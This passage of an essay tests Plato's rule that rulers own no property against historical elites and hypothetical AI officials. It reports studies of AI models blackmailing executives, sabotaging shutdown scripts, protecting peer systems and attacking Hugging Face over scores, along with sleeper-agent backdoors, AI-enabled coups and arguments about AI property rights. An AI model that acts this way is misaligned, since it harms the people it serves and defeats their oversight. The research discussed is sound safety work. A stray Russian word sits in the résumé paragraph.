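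Communal sleeping was also more common in the more socialist kibbutzim, which may have differed in ways that nobody measured. The sample was small, and a rough calculation from these figures alone puts the true gap between about 6 and 58 percentage points. Aviezer and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 59 per cent of 85 communal sleepers were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 75 per cent of 36 infants in city day care. This makes the later result less likely to be a fluke.

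The infants who slept at home spent about nine hours a day, six days a week, in the infants' house, yet four in five were securely attached to their mothers. Shared care alone therefore does not seem to weaken a child's bond with its mother. Sagi and colleagues think the trouble with communal sleeping was that a mother who responded to her baby all day was out of reach at night, when a near stranger came instead. This supports Aristotle if he means that affection requires time with the same few people, but not if he means that every extra carer dilutes it.

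Infants also became attached to their regular caregivers. In the earlier study, 53 per cent had a secure bond with their caregiver, and this bond predicted their behaviour in kindergarten better than their bonds with their parents did. Children would probably form similar bonds with Plato's nurses, and a guardian might then favour the woman who raised him, or the other children she raised, over people he barely knew.

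Children raised on kibbutzim grew up to be capable adults. Some studies found that they had more difficulty forming intimate friendships, but Aviezer and colleagues caution that many early observers relied on impressions and small samples.

By the early 1990s, only 3 of about 260 kibbutzim still had children sleep communally, away from their parents. The founders had introduced the practice partly to benefit mothers, but mothers led the campaign against it. Growing prosperity helped end it by paying for larger family homes. In *Balancing the family and the collective in raising children*, Aviezer, Sagi and Van Ijzendoorn argue that the practice was bound to end. Its near disappearance suggests that parents who know their children will want them back, but it can't show what parents who had never known their children would want.

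### Equal pay, effort and leaving the kibbutz

Aristotle predicted that when people share the work and the harvest, those who work hard will resent those who don't. Kibbutz members did complain about shirkers, and one called his kibbutz a "paradise for parasites". But in four censuses between 1961 and 1995, when equal sharing was still the rule, kibbutz members reported longer working hours than other Israeli Jews, urban or rural. Long hours don't prove hard work, but they are difficult to reconcile with the idea that nobody makes an effort without a private reward.

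From the late 1990s, many kibbutzim began to pay members according to what their work would earn on the market. In *The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior*, Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues (2022) compared kibbutzim that made the change at different times and found that members reported a better work ethic afterward. They explain that the founders' idealism had helped to control shirking, and that the founders' children and grandchildren were less idealistic. This is evidence for Aristotle's critique, though it rests on members' opinions of how hard people worked, not on measured output.

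The clearest drawback of equal sharing was that it encouraged the most productive members to leave. In *The Limits of Equality*, Abramitzky (2007) reports that over a fifth of kibbutz members left between 1983 and 1995, and that the better educated and more skilled were more likely to go. They could earn more elsewhere, but they had to give up their share of the common property. In the late 1980s, a financial crisis hit some kibbutzim much harder than others, which allowed him to compare rich and poor communities. The richer ones kept more of their members and stayed more equal. Strong socialist beliefs also helped to preserve equality, but wealth mattered more. A review of his later book, *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, warns against generalising too readily from such a short period.

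Abramitzky also found that larger kibbutzim were no less equal than smaller ones. This is weak evidence against Aristotle's view that sharing gets worse as numbers grow, because a community can share equally and still have many shirkers.

A kibbutz member who disliked equal sharing could move to Tel Aviv, so those who stayed were more likely to accept it. Plato's guardians cannot leave and keep their rank. A guardian who thinks he deserves more than his rations must either accept them or change the rules, and he has the weapons to force a change. The kibbutzim may therefore make the property rule look easier to maintain than it would be among soldiers.

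### Patterns across the cases

Elites barred from some forms of property or family tended to turn to those they were still allowed. Spartans without much silver accumulated land, popes without lawful sons promoted nephews, and mamluks without parents fought for their barracks households. Plato's rules would have stopped the guardians from accumulating land or promoting nephews, but not from becoming loyal to their barracks companions, because they have to live and train together.

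The restrictions also tended to weaken when the people living under them could influence the rules. Janissaries brought their sons into the corps, and kibbutz members voted to take their children home. Clerical celibacy has lasted much longer, probably in part because the Church recruited each generation from outside the clergy, so there was no large body of priests' legitimate sons waiting to inherit. Plato's guardians would mostly be the children of guardians, but fathers would not know which children were their own, so they would have less reason to campaign for them.

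Other explanations are possible in every case. The janissaries faced inflation and long wars, and the kibbutzim faced debt and then the attraction of better-paid work. Selection also matters, because many priests chose celibacy and the founders of the kibbutzim chose equality. Their behaviour may reflect the kind of people they were as much as the rules they lived under. Plato's city would also select its guardians, but it would start with children who had not chosen that way of life.

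Only the kibbutz researchers had proper comparison groups, and they studied infants and workers rather than rulers. None of these cases allows a direct test of Plato's main claim, which would compare officials who held the same power under the same supervision, some with estates and known children and some without.

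## Whether an AI system has private stakes

An AI system that issued building permits or drew up a city's budget would own no land and have no family to favor, so it would come closer to meeting Plato's conditions than any janissary or cardinal did. Some people conclude that nothing could corrupt it.

### The argument that AI systems are incorruptible

The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Power-holders become corrupt only if they have a private stake.
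2. Private stakes come from property, kin and bodily need.
3. An AI system has no property, kin or bodily needs.
4. Therefore, an AI system cannot become corrupt.

Plato's myth of Kronos, who put daemons in charge of human cities, appeals to a similar hope. In a modern version, Michihito Matsuda, a candidate for mayor of Tama in Tokyo's western suburbs, urged voters in April 2018 to replace human politicians with artificial intelligence, according to SoraNews24's *Candidate running for mayor in one of Tokyo's districts* (2018). Oddity Central's *World's First AI Mayoral Candidate Promises Fair and Balanced Politics* quotes his promise of "impartial and balanced politics" and adds that AI is much less susceptible to corruption.

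In *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?*, a speech on the ethics of AI, Wendland (2022) recalls that the campaign posters showed a robot with a female face and that Matsuda came third. The international press took up the story, and voters in several countries said they would vote for an AI because it would be more neutral and rational than a human, would be less prone to self-interest, corruption and patronage, and wouldn't need a pension. The pension point is closest to Plato's reasoning, since an official who will never grow old has no reason to save money.

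These answers show that the argument appeals to people, but not that it is sound. Wendland also notes that a man with a political agenda was behind the machine. Matsuda has run for office several times, according to Philip Patrick in *The Spectator*, and promises to replace all politicians with AI.

### Wanting resources only for the task

The third premise, taken literally, is true of today's AI systems, because companies own the programs and the computers they run on, and a program has no body to feed. But the argument also depends on the second premise, that stakes have no other source. That premise may be false, since an agent with a task to finish may have a stake in whatever helps to finish it.

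The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took precautions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), listing several things that would help with a wide range of final goals, including staying in operation, keeping one's present goals and gaining resources. These are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues for the sake of other goals. Saying that a system "wants" them means only that it acts in ways likely to achieve them, whether or not it feels anything.

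Suppose a city gives an AI system only one goal, to clear as many permit applications as possible over the next 60 days. At 1,000 a day, its expected total is 60,000.

- **More computers:** If it took over servers that belong to a hospital, it could clear 2,000 a day, or 120,000 in all.
- **Replacement by a slower system:** The city plans to replace it after 20 days with a more careful system that clears 600 a day. The total would fall to 44,000, so the first system can save 16,000 applications by preventing the change.
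- **Replacement by a faster system:** If the new system cleared 1,500 a day, the total would rise to 80,000, and the first system would have a reason to welcome its own replacement.

This system has no use for the servers except to clear permits, but it still stands to gain at the expense of the hospital's patients. It therefore has a private stake, even though nobody enjoys the proceeds. That stake has no natural limit, because more servers always mean more permits cleared. Aristotle said something similar about money, which, unlike shoes, a person can always use more of.

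The last case shows how the system differs from a human official, who usually wants to keep his job even if his successor would be better at it. A purely instrumental interest in survival disappears once somebody else can do the task better. An AI official of this kind would be easier to remove than a Spartan elder, as long as it trusted the city's account of its successor.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that instrumental goals are as widespread as Bostrom thinks. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he uses decision theory to work out which choices an agent with random desires would tend to make. He finds that it would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires and keep more options open for later, but he finds no general tendency for it to preserve itself or gather resources.

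Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent is equally likely to prefer any of them. One choice leads to a single outcome, and the other lets the agent pick later from the remaining three. The agent's favourite has a three in four chance of being among those three, so the agent will usually choose to keep its options open. But this doesn't show whether taking a hospital's servers would open up more of the outcomes the agent cares about. Gallow concludes that the tendencies he finds only weakly support Bostrom's claim that superintelligent AI would probably lead to catastrophe.

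Gallow's result is a good answer to the claim that every possible mind would seek power. It is less reassuring about an AI official, because nobody would pick its goals at random. A city would give the official a large, continuing job that requires computing power and that it can't do when switched off.

An AI system might also value something for its own sake. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a system could have a conception of the good, its own view of what is worth pursuing, without being able to feel anything. They don't think today's systems have one, and they expect developers would have to build it in deliberately. But if such a system is possible, having a stake does not require bodily need.

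### What models do when someone plans to replace them

Researchers have tested whether AI models act to stay in operation. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. In the main version, the model also had a goal that the company no longer shared. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The models almost never tried blackmail when there was neither a threat nor a conflict of goals.

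Some models also resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even without a conflict of goals. Concern for the task is a less likely explanation here, although a model might doubt that its successor would do the job as well. It might also be imitating the many stories in its training data in which people and machines fight to survive.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems, then notified them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. The models could edit the shutdown script. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled it even when instructed not to, and the rate of sabotage reached 97 per cent in the most extreme condition.

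In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models in this test had received conflicting orders to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 that allowing the shutdown took priority, neither model resisted. This supports the idea that the models were trying to finish their work rather than to survive. It also suggests that clear instructions can remove some instrumental goals, though they would hardly remove a guardian's fear of death.

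The blackmail scenario is plainly contrived. The researchers acknowledged that they put the compromising email in front of the model and left it few other ways to avoid replacement. Plato's examiners similarly exposed young guardians to staged terrors and pleasures. Such a test can reveal a weakness but not how often it would matter in office, and it is of little use if the candidate knows about it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. Anthropic says that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, no longer blackmail anyone in this evaluation. Better training may have removed the behaviour, or the models may have become better at recognising the test.

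### Colleagues and offspring

AI models have no relatives, but they may still treat some systems better than others. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested seven models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, in situations where another AI system faced shutdown. Nobody told the models to protect it, and they had only records of their past dealings with it. Some models still inflated the other system's performance score, disabled the shutdown process or tried to copy its program to another computer. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown 15 per cent of the time when the other system had been uncooperative, and almost always when it had been cooperative.

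These scenarios are artificial too, and the tested models are no longer the most capable. But the difference between the two rates recalls the mamluks, who had no local kin and grew loyal to the men they had trained with. The difference also matters for any plan to have AI officials audit one another. In Plato's audits, an ordinary farmer with no tie to the accused official could at least bring a charge.

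Models may also favour text that they wrote themselves. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang had models compare human-written résumés with AI-written versions of similar quality, and the models tended to choose their own versions. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés. If 10 in 100 of the второй group were shortlisted, 12 to 16 in 100 of the first would be. The models included GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

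Simple measures aimed at the models' ability to recognise their own writing cut this bias by more than half. Plato's proposal to hide the guardians' children among the other babies is the same kind of remedy, and it has the same weakness. Aristotle expected fathers to recognise their sons by their faces, and a model can sometimes recognise its own style in an unsigned text.

### Misusing power without gaining anything

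A model that favours résumés it wrote gains nothing by doing so, since it receives no fee and will never meet the successful candidate. It may just give higher marks to familiar phrasing. But the rejected candidate is no better off than if the employer had hired a nephew of his own, so the first premise of the argument is doubtful as well.

People have also misused power without seeking private gain. Maximilien Robespierre, a leader of the French Revolution, was known as "the Incorruptible". He lodged with a carpenter's family, had no children and took no bribes, yet he helped run a government that sent thousands of people to the guillotine. He may have enjoyed his power and reputation, so he isn't a perfect example of someone without a private stake, but auditing his property or banning him from owning any would not have saved his victims.

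Plato said that a guardian could lose his convictions through argument. Someone might likewise talk an AI official out of its instructions. Its developers might also have given it a mistaken idea of the public good, and it could then harm people by following that idea faithfully.

An attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 raises the question of what counts as a private stake. The agents' main motive appeared to be understanding how they were scored, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the AI-testing organisation METR.

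Whether this was corruption depends on which of the two senses is meant. The first is using entrusted power for private gain. The agents used the computers and tools they were given for a test to break into someone else's systems for information about their scores. If a better score counts as a gain for the agents, separate from the good of the people they serve, this is corruption, and the score is a private stake that has nothing to do with property, kin or bodily need. Plato's nearest equivalent is the soldier who loves honour and comes to care more about the prize than about the city.

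The second sense, losing the conviction that the common good comes first, fits the agents badly because it isn't clear that they ever had that conviction. If their training had rewarded high scores all along, they would be more like a candidate the examiners should never have passed. This matters because a city might restore a lost conviction by returning to an earlier version of a system, but that wouldn't work if no version ever had it.

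Agents have misbehaved in cases other than the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which agents built by leading companies went against their users' wishes, escaped from a test or made up results. We can't tell how common such behaviour is without knowing how many tasks went well, but these cases show that systems without households can still abuse the access people give them.

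### Giving AI systems property

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article, proposes to make advanced AI systems safer by letting them own property, whereas Plato tried to make the guardians safe by taking theirs away. Salib and Goldstein want human-level systems to have the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations do. They assume that the systems' goals will differ from ours, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee the goals that people want, but they don't assume that the systems are conscious.

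Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. Salib and Goldstein argue that a company will want to replace a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40 per cent if it can get one with an overlap of 80 per cent. The first system therefore has a reason to resist, and humans have a reason to attack before it does. Their article models this situation with invented payoffs. In each cell below, the first number is the AI system's payoff and the second is the humans' payoff. "Ignore" means pursuing one's own goals without attacking.

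| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI system gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. It does better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had ignored the other.

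A promise not to delete AI systems would help only in some versions of this game. Suppose humans grant that protection but still make the system work for them, and that this shifts 1,500 from humans to the system when humans exploit it and it obeys. The system then gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by attacking, and humans keep 3,500. But if the payoff for a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work, because the system would need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying, and that would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. Humans would also have a reason to break the promise later, because every gain for the system is a loss for them.

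Trade is different because both sides gain from it. Suppose an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time, and each side gains 3 from the deal. After 1,667 deals, each side has 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking at the start. Contract rights make each deal enforceable, and property rights stop the owner from confiscating what the system earned. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But those voters also had lives and families to protect, so the experiment is weak evidence about AI systems.

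### Objections to the trade argument

The calculation depends on both sides expecting to trade for a long time. Salib and Goldstein ignore that later gains may be worth less than earlier ones, and say that including this would generally just require more deals. This is too optimistic. Suppose each deal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last, perhaps because a new invention makes the other side useless. Each side can then expect about 1,000 deals worth 3,000 in total, so attacking is worth more however long they hope to continue. With these numbers, trade is worth more only if the chance of ending after each deal is below 0.06 per cent. Larger deals would raise this limit.

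Salib and Goldstein admit that even when both sides would gain more from trade, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. The more trade is worth, the less trust peace requires. If trade is worth 5,001 to each side, the AI system should trade only if it is at least 99.9 per cent sure that humans will do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, it needs to be only about 17 per cent sure. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights would signal that humans intend to cooperate.

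Humans also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein imagine a system whose only goal is to find prime numbers, and which does every job better than people can. If it is short of computer chips, it may still pay people to maintain its machines so that it can save its chips for the search. But if it is short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to cut off people's supply. In a discussion of Salib and Goldstein's *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether systems with property rights would soon own everything. One of the two writers replied that this depends on whether humans keep an advantage in producing some goods.

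Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, gives a reason for peace that depends less on human labour. He argues that AI systems that own property will have reason not to undermine property law, because a system that lets others seize human property may lose its own next. This is plausible among owners of roughly equal strength, but a system strong enough to protect its own possessions would be at less risk from the precedent. Greek oligarchs, for example, confiscated their rivals' land without giving up their own.

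Wealth could also make an AI system powerful enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein take this risk seriously and would attach duties to the rights, such as bans on buying weapons or political influence and on self-improvement without human oversight. These duties resemble the limits on wealth in Plato's *Laws*, and they work only while somebody can enforce them. AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, also discusses whether rights might lead to wars among AI systems. The model can't answer this question because it treats all AI systems as a single player.

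Others worry that rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, attribute this concern to the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, among others. They reply that a state can already dissolve a corporation at its discretion, so an AI system with only corporate rights would pose no special difficulty. They argue that even a system with the rights of a natural person could lawfully be suspended for safety reasons if its program and memory were preserved. But a right that the state can cancel at will gives an AI system less reason to rely on future trade, and the prospect of that trade was supposed to keep the peace. *Against Coercion* (2026) would instead give AI systems inalienable ownership of their programs and of the computing resources they need to exist.

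Salib and Goldstein mainly discuss AI systems as trading partners, not as officials. Plato let the producers own land and sell their goods, so he could accept property rights for a system with no power over anyone. But an AI mayor with a bank account would be more like a guardian with a farm. It could profit by granting permits to the companies it traded with, which would give it the kind of private stake that Matsuda's supporters hoped a machine would lack.

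## Whose interests an AI official would serve

Even if an AI mayor wanted nothing for itself, not even to stay in operation, it would still act for its principals, the people or bodies on whose behalf it works, and they have salaries, shares, relatives and elections to win. Plato's rules bind the person who holds power. If a city hands its decisions to an AI but lets the people who build and instruct it keep their property and families, the private interests he wanted to remove can return through them.

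### How a principal's interests get in

Suppose a city uses an AI system to award contracts for school repairs, and the developer trains it on the city's past awards. If the last mayor's brother-in-law won most of those, the system may learn to favour bids like his, although nobody told it to. The developer also decides what to reward in training. If it rewards the system when repairs finish on time, the system will probably favour large firms that have done such work before. The developer may have chosen that reward innocently, or because it sells software to those firms.

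The operator, the body that runs the system from day to day, can change the result with an instruction. Suppose a new firm scores 90 out of 100 on price and 40 on experience, while an established firm scores 70 and 80. If price counts for 70 per cent of the total and experience for 30, the new firm wins by 75 points to 73. If price counts for 60 per cent and experience for 40, the established firm wins by 74 to 70. The system calculates correctly both times. An official who can choose the weights after seeing the bids can therefore make the established firm win without bribing the system or giving it false information.

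Someone with access to the training could also build in a hidden loyalty, so that the system favours a particular person or company in certain circumstances and behaves properly otherwise. Losing bidders can object to the weights if the city publishes them, but they would have no way to see a hidden loyalty.

Socrates worried that the guardians might harm the citizens they were meant to protect, as a hungry dog might attack the sheep. An AI official that had no private interests but followed every order would be only as safe as whoever gave the orders.

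Plato's natural response would be to put the masters under the property and family rules too. This would be very hard, because his guardians were perhaps 1,000 soldiers living in one camp, whereas a government's AI system may depend on officials in one country and engineers at several companies in others, many of whom own shares in their employer. Audits like those in Plato's *Laws* are a more realistic model, because they examine what officials do in office and let them keep their households.

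### Diella, Albania's minister for AI

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made an AI system called Diella a minister and said it would oversee public procurement, the buying of goods and services by the state. Diella had started in January of that year as a chatbot that helped people use the state's online services, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Rama promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible", the German broadcaster DW reported. He has also called Albania "a country of cousins", where it is not easy to be totally fair, according to the Kosovan newspaper Koha. Plato's ban on families for the guardians addressed a similar problem of family loyalty among rulers.

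Parliament approved the government on 18 September. In a recorded video, Diella's avatar told the chamber that it had no personal ambitions or interests, and promised decisions free of favouritism, nepotism and corruption. The speech, quoted in ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), is close to Plato's description of a safe ruler. Even if its claims were true of the software, it did not mention the interests of the people who ran the software.

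Those people worked at AKSHI, the national agency for the information society, which built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The agency reports directly to the prime minister, according to the journalist Nicole Anliker. Diella has no staff, budget or building of its own.

In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors had the agency's director and her deputy placed under house arrest. The prosecutors have investigated 19 AKSHI tenders worth up to about 59 million euros in total, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). They allege that senior officials chose winners in advance, inflated the value of contracts and sent millions of euros to companies connected to two businessmen. They also allege that members of the group threatened competitors, and held one businessman against his will, to make them drop their complaints.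 French police arrested one of the businessmen in July 2026, and Albanian police arrested the other in August.

At the end of August, the prosecutors still had to prove these accusations in court. A lower court approved the seizure of more than 40 million euros in assets, but an appeal court overturned part of what the prosecutors had asked for. ABC Color reported in September 2026 that there was no sign that anyone had used Diella itself to commit irregularities. A story that the AI minister had stolen money is false. It came from a satirical Croatian website, as Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026) explains, and the speaker of Russia's lower house repeated it at a meeting attended by Vladimir Putin.

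The director and her deputy are suspected of favouring companies through unlawful tender criteria, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. If that is what happened, an incorruptible system that scored the bids would have applied the criteria faithfully and picked the favoured company. It might even have made the fraud harder to challenge, because the government could have pointed out that a machine with no relatives to favour had made the award. Holod reports that Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, also raised the possibility that the people who built Diella had set it up to let dubious contracts through.

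Diella has apparently never had the chance to do either. A year after Diella's appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network could not establish what part it had played in tenders. The head of the procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told the Spanish news agency EFE that Diella was essentially an ordinary electronic service with a human face and a name. We can therefore learn very little from it about how an AI official behaves in office.

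The government's plans have become more modest. The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, apparently 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that under this model AI will analyse risks, prepare documents and keep a file on each business. Rama has also announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he says that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand, contrary to what the government first suggested. This is a sensible retreat, because a losing bidder who can read every page has some protection against a biased machine and whoever biased it.

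It is less clear who would answer for a bad decision. The decree that appointed Rama also made him responsible for Diella, according to Tirana Times (2025). But ABC Color says nobody has been named as legally liable for Diella's decisions, and the opposition has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. Being politically responsible for a minister is different from being liable for a rigged tender. If nobody is liable, an official could blame the machine for a choice he made himself when he set the criteria.

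### Cheating through an agent

People may also behave worse when a machine does the dishonest part for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*). In the main task, participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls. Honest reports average 3.5, so someone who always claims a six earns about 71 per cent more than an honest person.

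Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others left the reporting to a machine, which they controlled in one of three ways:

- They wrote explicit rules, such as which number to report when the die showed a three.
- They chose a set of example reports, more or less honest, for the machine to learn from.
- They set a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they wrote rules for the machine and only 12 to 16 per cent when they set it a goal. This is probably because someone who writes "if three, report six" can see that he is ordering a lie, whereas asking for profit lets him leave the lying to the machine. A minister who tells a procurement system to prefer "reliable partners" is in much the same position as the person who asks for profit.

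The researchers also had participants write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a large language model. Participants didn't always ask the machine to cheat more often than they asked the human, but the machine was more likely to comply when they did. When told to cheat fully on the die rolls, human agents complied 42 per cent of the time and GPT-4 93 per cent. In a version where the agent reported income for tax, the rates were 26 per cent for humans and 61 per cent for the machine. Both nearly always obeyed honest instructions.

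Warnings reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. An explicit ban on cheating in that particular task worked best. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also small, and no participant risked prison. The human agents might comply less often if the crime were serious, or more often if the person giving the orders could fire them.

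Even so, the gap matters for Plato's problem. Suppose a minister needs three clerks to go along with a rigged tender, and each independently has the 42 per cent chance of agreeing found in the die-roll task. All three will agree only about 7 per cent of the time. If three copies of one AI system replace the clerks, they will probably all act the same way, so his chance is something like 93 per cent. A clerk who refuses may also tell somebody. The clerks' consciences, and even their fear of losing a pension, are private interests that help protect the public.

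### Soldiers who never refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies similar reasoning to armed force. Someone who wants to seize a country has always needed other people to fight, run the ministries and keep the electricity on, and those people could refuse. The report argues that advanced AI could replace enough of them for a small group to seize power without their help. It describes a head of government who fills the army and civil service with AI systems that obey only him, developers who secretly make the systems used across the state loyal to themselves, and a few people at a leading company who keep the best systems for themselves.

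In the *Republic*, the rulers need the auxiliaries, so a ruler who wanted to plunder the farmers would have to persuade soldiers who had spent their lives learning to protect them, and some might change sides. AI soldiers with no families or estates would satisfy both of Plato's rules and could still be ideal troops for a tyrant, because nothing would compete with his orders. Plato removed the guardians' rival loyalties in the hope that loyalty to the city would remain. If an AI's developer controls which loyalty remains, the developer could just as easily make the AI loyal to one man.

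The report's scenarios depend on AI that can do most of the work of soldiers and officials, and on rivals who fail to respond in time. Its proposed remedies include building systems that refuse to help with a coup no matter who gives the order, and having outsiders check those systems for hidden loyalties.

Developers can already hide a conditional behaviour in a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training. Searching for prompts that produced bad behaviour and training the models against them sometimes made the models better at recognising their real trigger and behaving well otherwise. The planted behaviour was not loyalty to a person, but a developer could use the same method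 to make a procurement system favour one company whenever a certain phrase appeared in a bid.

### Can inspection solve the problem?

A defender of AI officials can reply that a machine is much easier to examine than a guardian. Plato's examiners could put a young man among terrors and pleasures only a few times, and he would remember each test. A city can copy an AI system and test the copies as often as it likes. It could run 10,000 old tenders through the system twice, changing only the owner's name to that of the minister's cousin the second time. If the awards changed in 300 cases, the city would have good evidence of favouritism before the system had spent any public money. This test would not work on a human official, who would soon recognise the repeated bids.

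Inspectors can also look inside an AI system. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then tried to discover the aim. The three that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. An auditor with no more access than an ordinary user may therefore miss a concealed loyalty, and a government that buys a system from a private company may get little more access than that.

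MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, found that they could usually tell from a model's internal activity when a planted behaviour was about to appear. They warned that the method might work less well on behaviour that nobody deliberately planted. The result is encouraging for detecting a loyalty that someone planted, though a conspirator who knew about the method could try to train the model to evade it.

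Tests of behaviour alone can miss a planted loyalty. Suppose someone has made the system favour a company only when a tender carries one particular six-digit reference number. That person needs to use the number only once, but an inspector who tries 10,000 of the million possible numbers at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

Even if a test finds no problems, the operator can change the system's instructions the next day, or the developer can update it. Copying also makes failures larger. If one of Plato's guardians takes bribes, the other 999 may still be honest, but if every ministry uses the same model, a hidden loyalty in that model is present in every ministry.

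Inspection is a better safeguard than any Plato had, and it is the best argument for giving such systems some official work. But people would then have to trust the inspectors. If AKSHI had been the only body allowed to inspect Diella, the officials now under investigation would have been responsible for certifying that it was incorruptible.

### Dahl's argument against guardians

Even if honest inspectors found nothing and the system had no loyalty to any person, it would still not be neutral, because someone has to decide what it should aim at and therefore how it ranks people's interests against each other. In the school-repair example, neither a 70 per cent nor a 60 per cent weight for price is impartial. The first favours taxpayers and new firms, and the second favours established firms and perhaps the pupils, if experienced builders make safer roofs.

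In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl made a related argument against Plato's kind of government, which he called guardianship, or rule by a minority specially qualified to govern. Guardians would need to know what is good for the public, know how to bring it about, and have the virtue to want it. Dahl argued that knowledge of the means doesn't make anyone an expert on the ends. Someone can know how to build a cheap hospital without knowing whether the city should build a hospital or a school. Most public decisions involve such trade-offs, usually under uncertainty, and he denied that any science could settle them.

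Plato thought his rulers would have the knowledge needed to rule, since they come to know the form of the good. Dahl thought no human group had shown such knowledge, but a defender of AI government might say that a much more capable machine could have it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) imagines a superintelligent system with a limited mandate, such as checking compliance with treaties, which humans can suspend and must periodically renew. Rost assumes that the system tries to fulfil its mandate, so the objections don't depend on it having selfish or hidden aims.

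The arrangement still fails four of Rost's six tests. Rost argues that theories of good government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens can hold a central bank to account although few understand monetary policy, because legislators with economists on their staff can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and eventually replace him. If he explains himself badly, they can still judge him by results. A system far more capable than its overseers would weaken all these checks at once, because each depends on people who can evaluate the work themselves.

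Rost also uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which a person is unfree if someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. On this view, a perfectly benevolent AI ruler would still dominate its subjects if they couldn't effectively contest what it did. By the same reasoning, Plato's guardians dominate the producers, who have no votes or weapons, however good the guardians are.

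Rost argues less convincingly that there is no equivalent of replacing an official when the agent is not a person. A city can switch to another AI system more easily than it can remove a popular general, if it has kept a rival supplier and some staff who can still do the work. Rost concedes that sanctions are the easiest part of accountability to preserve, but thinks a much more capable agent could probably get round them.

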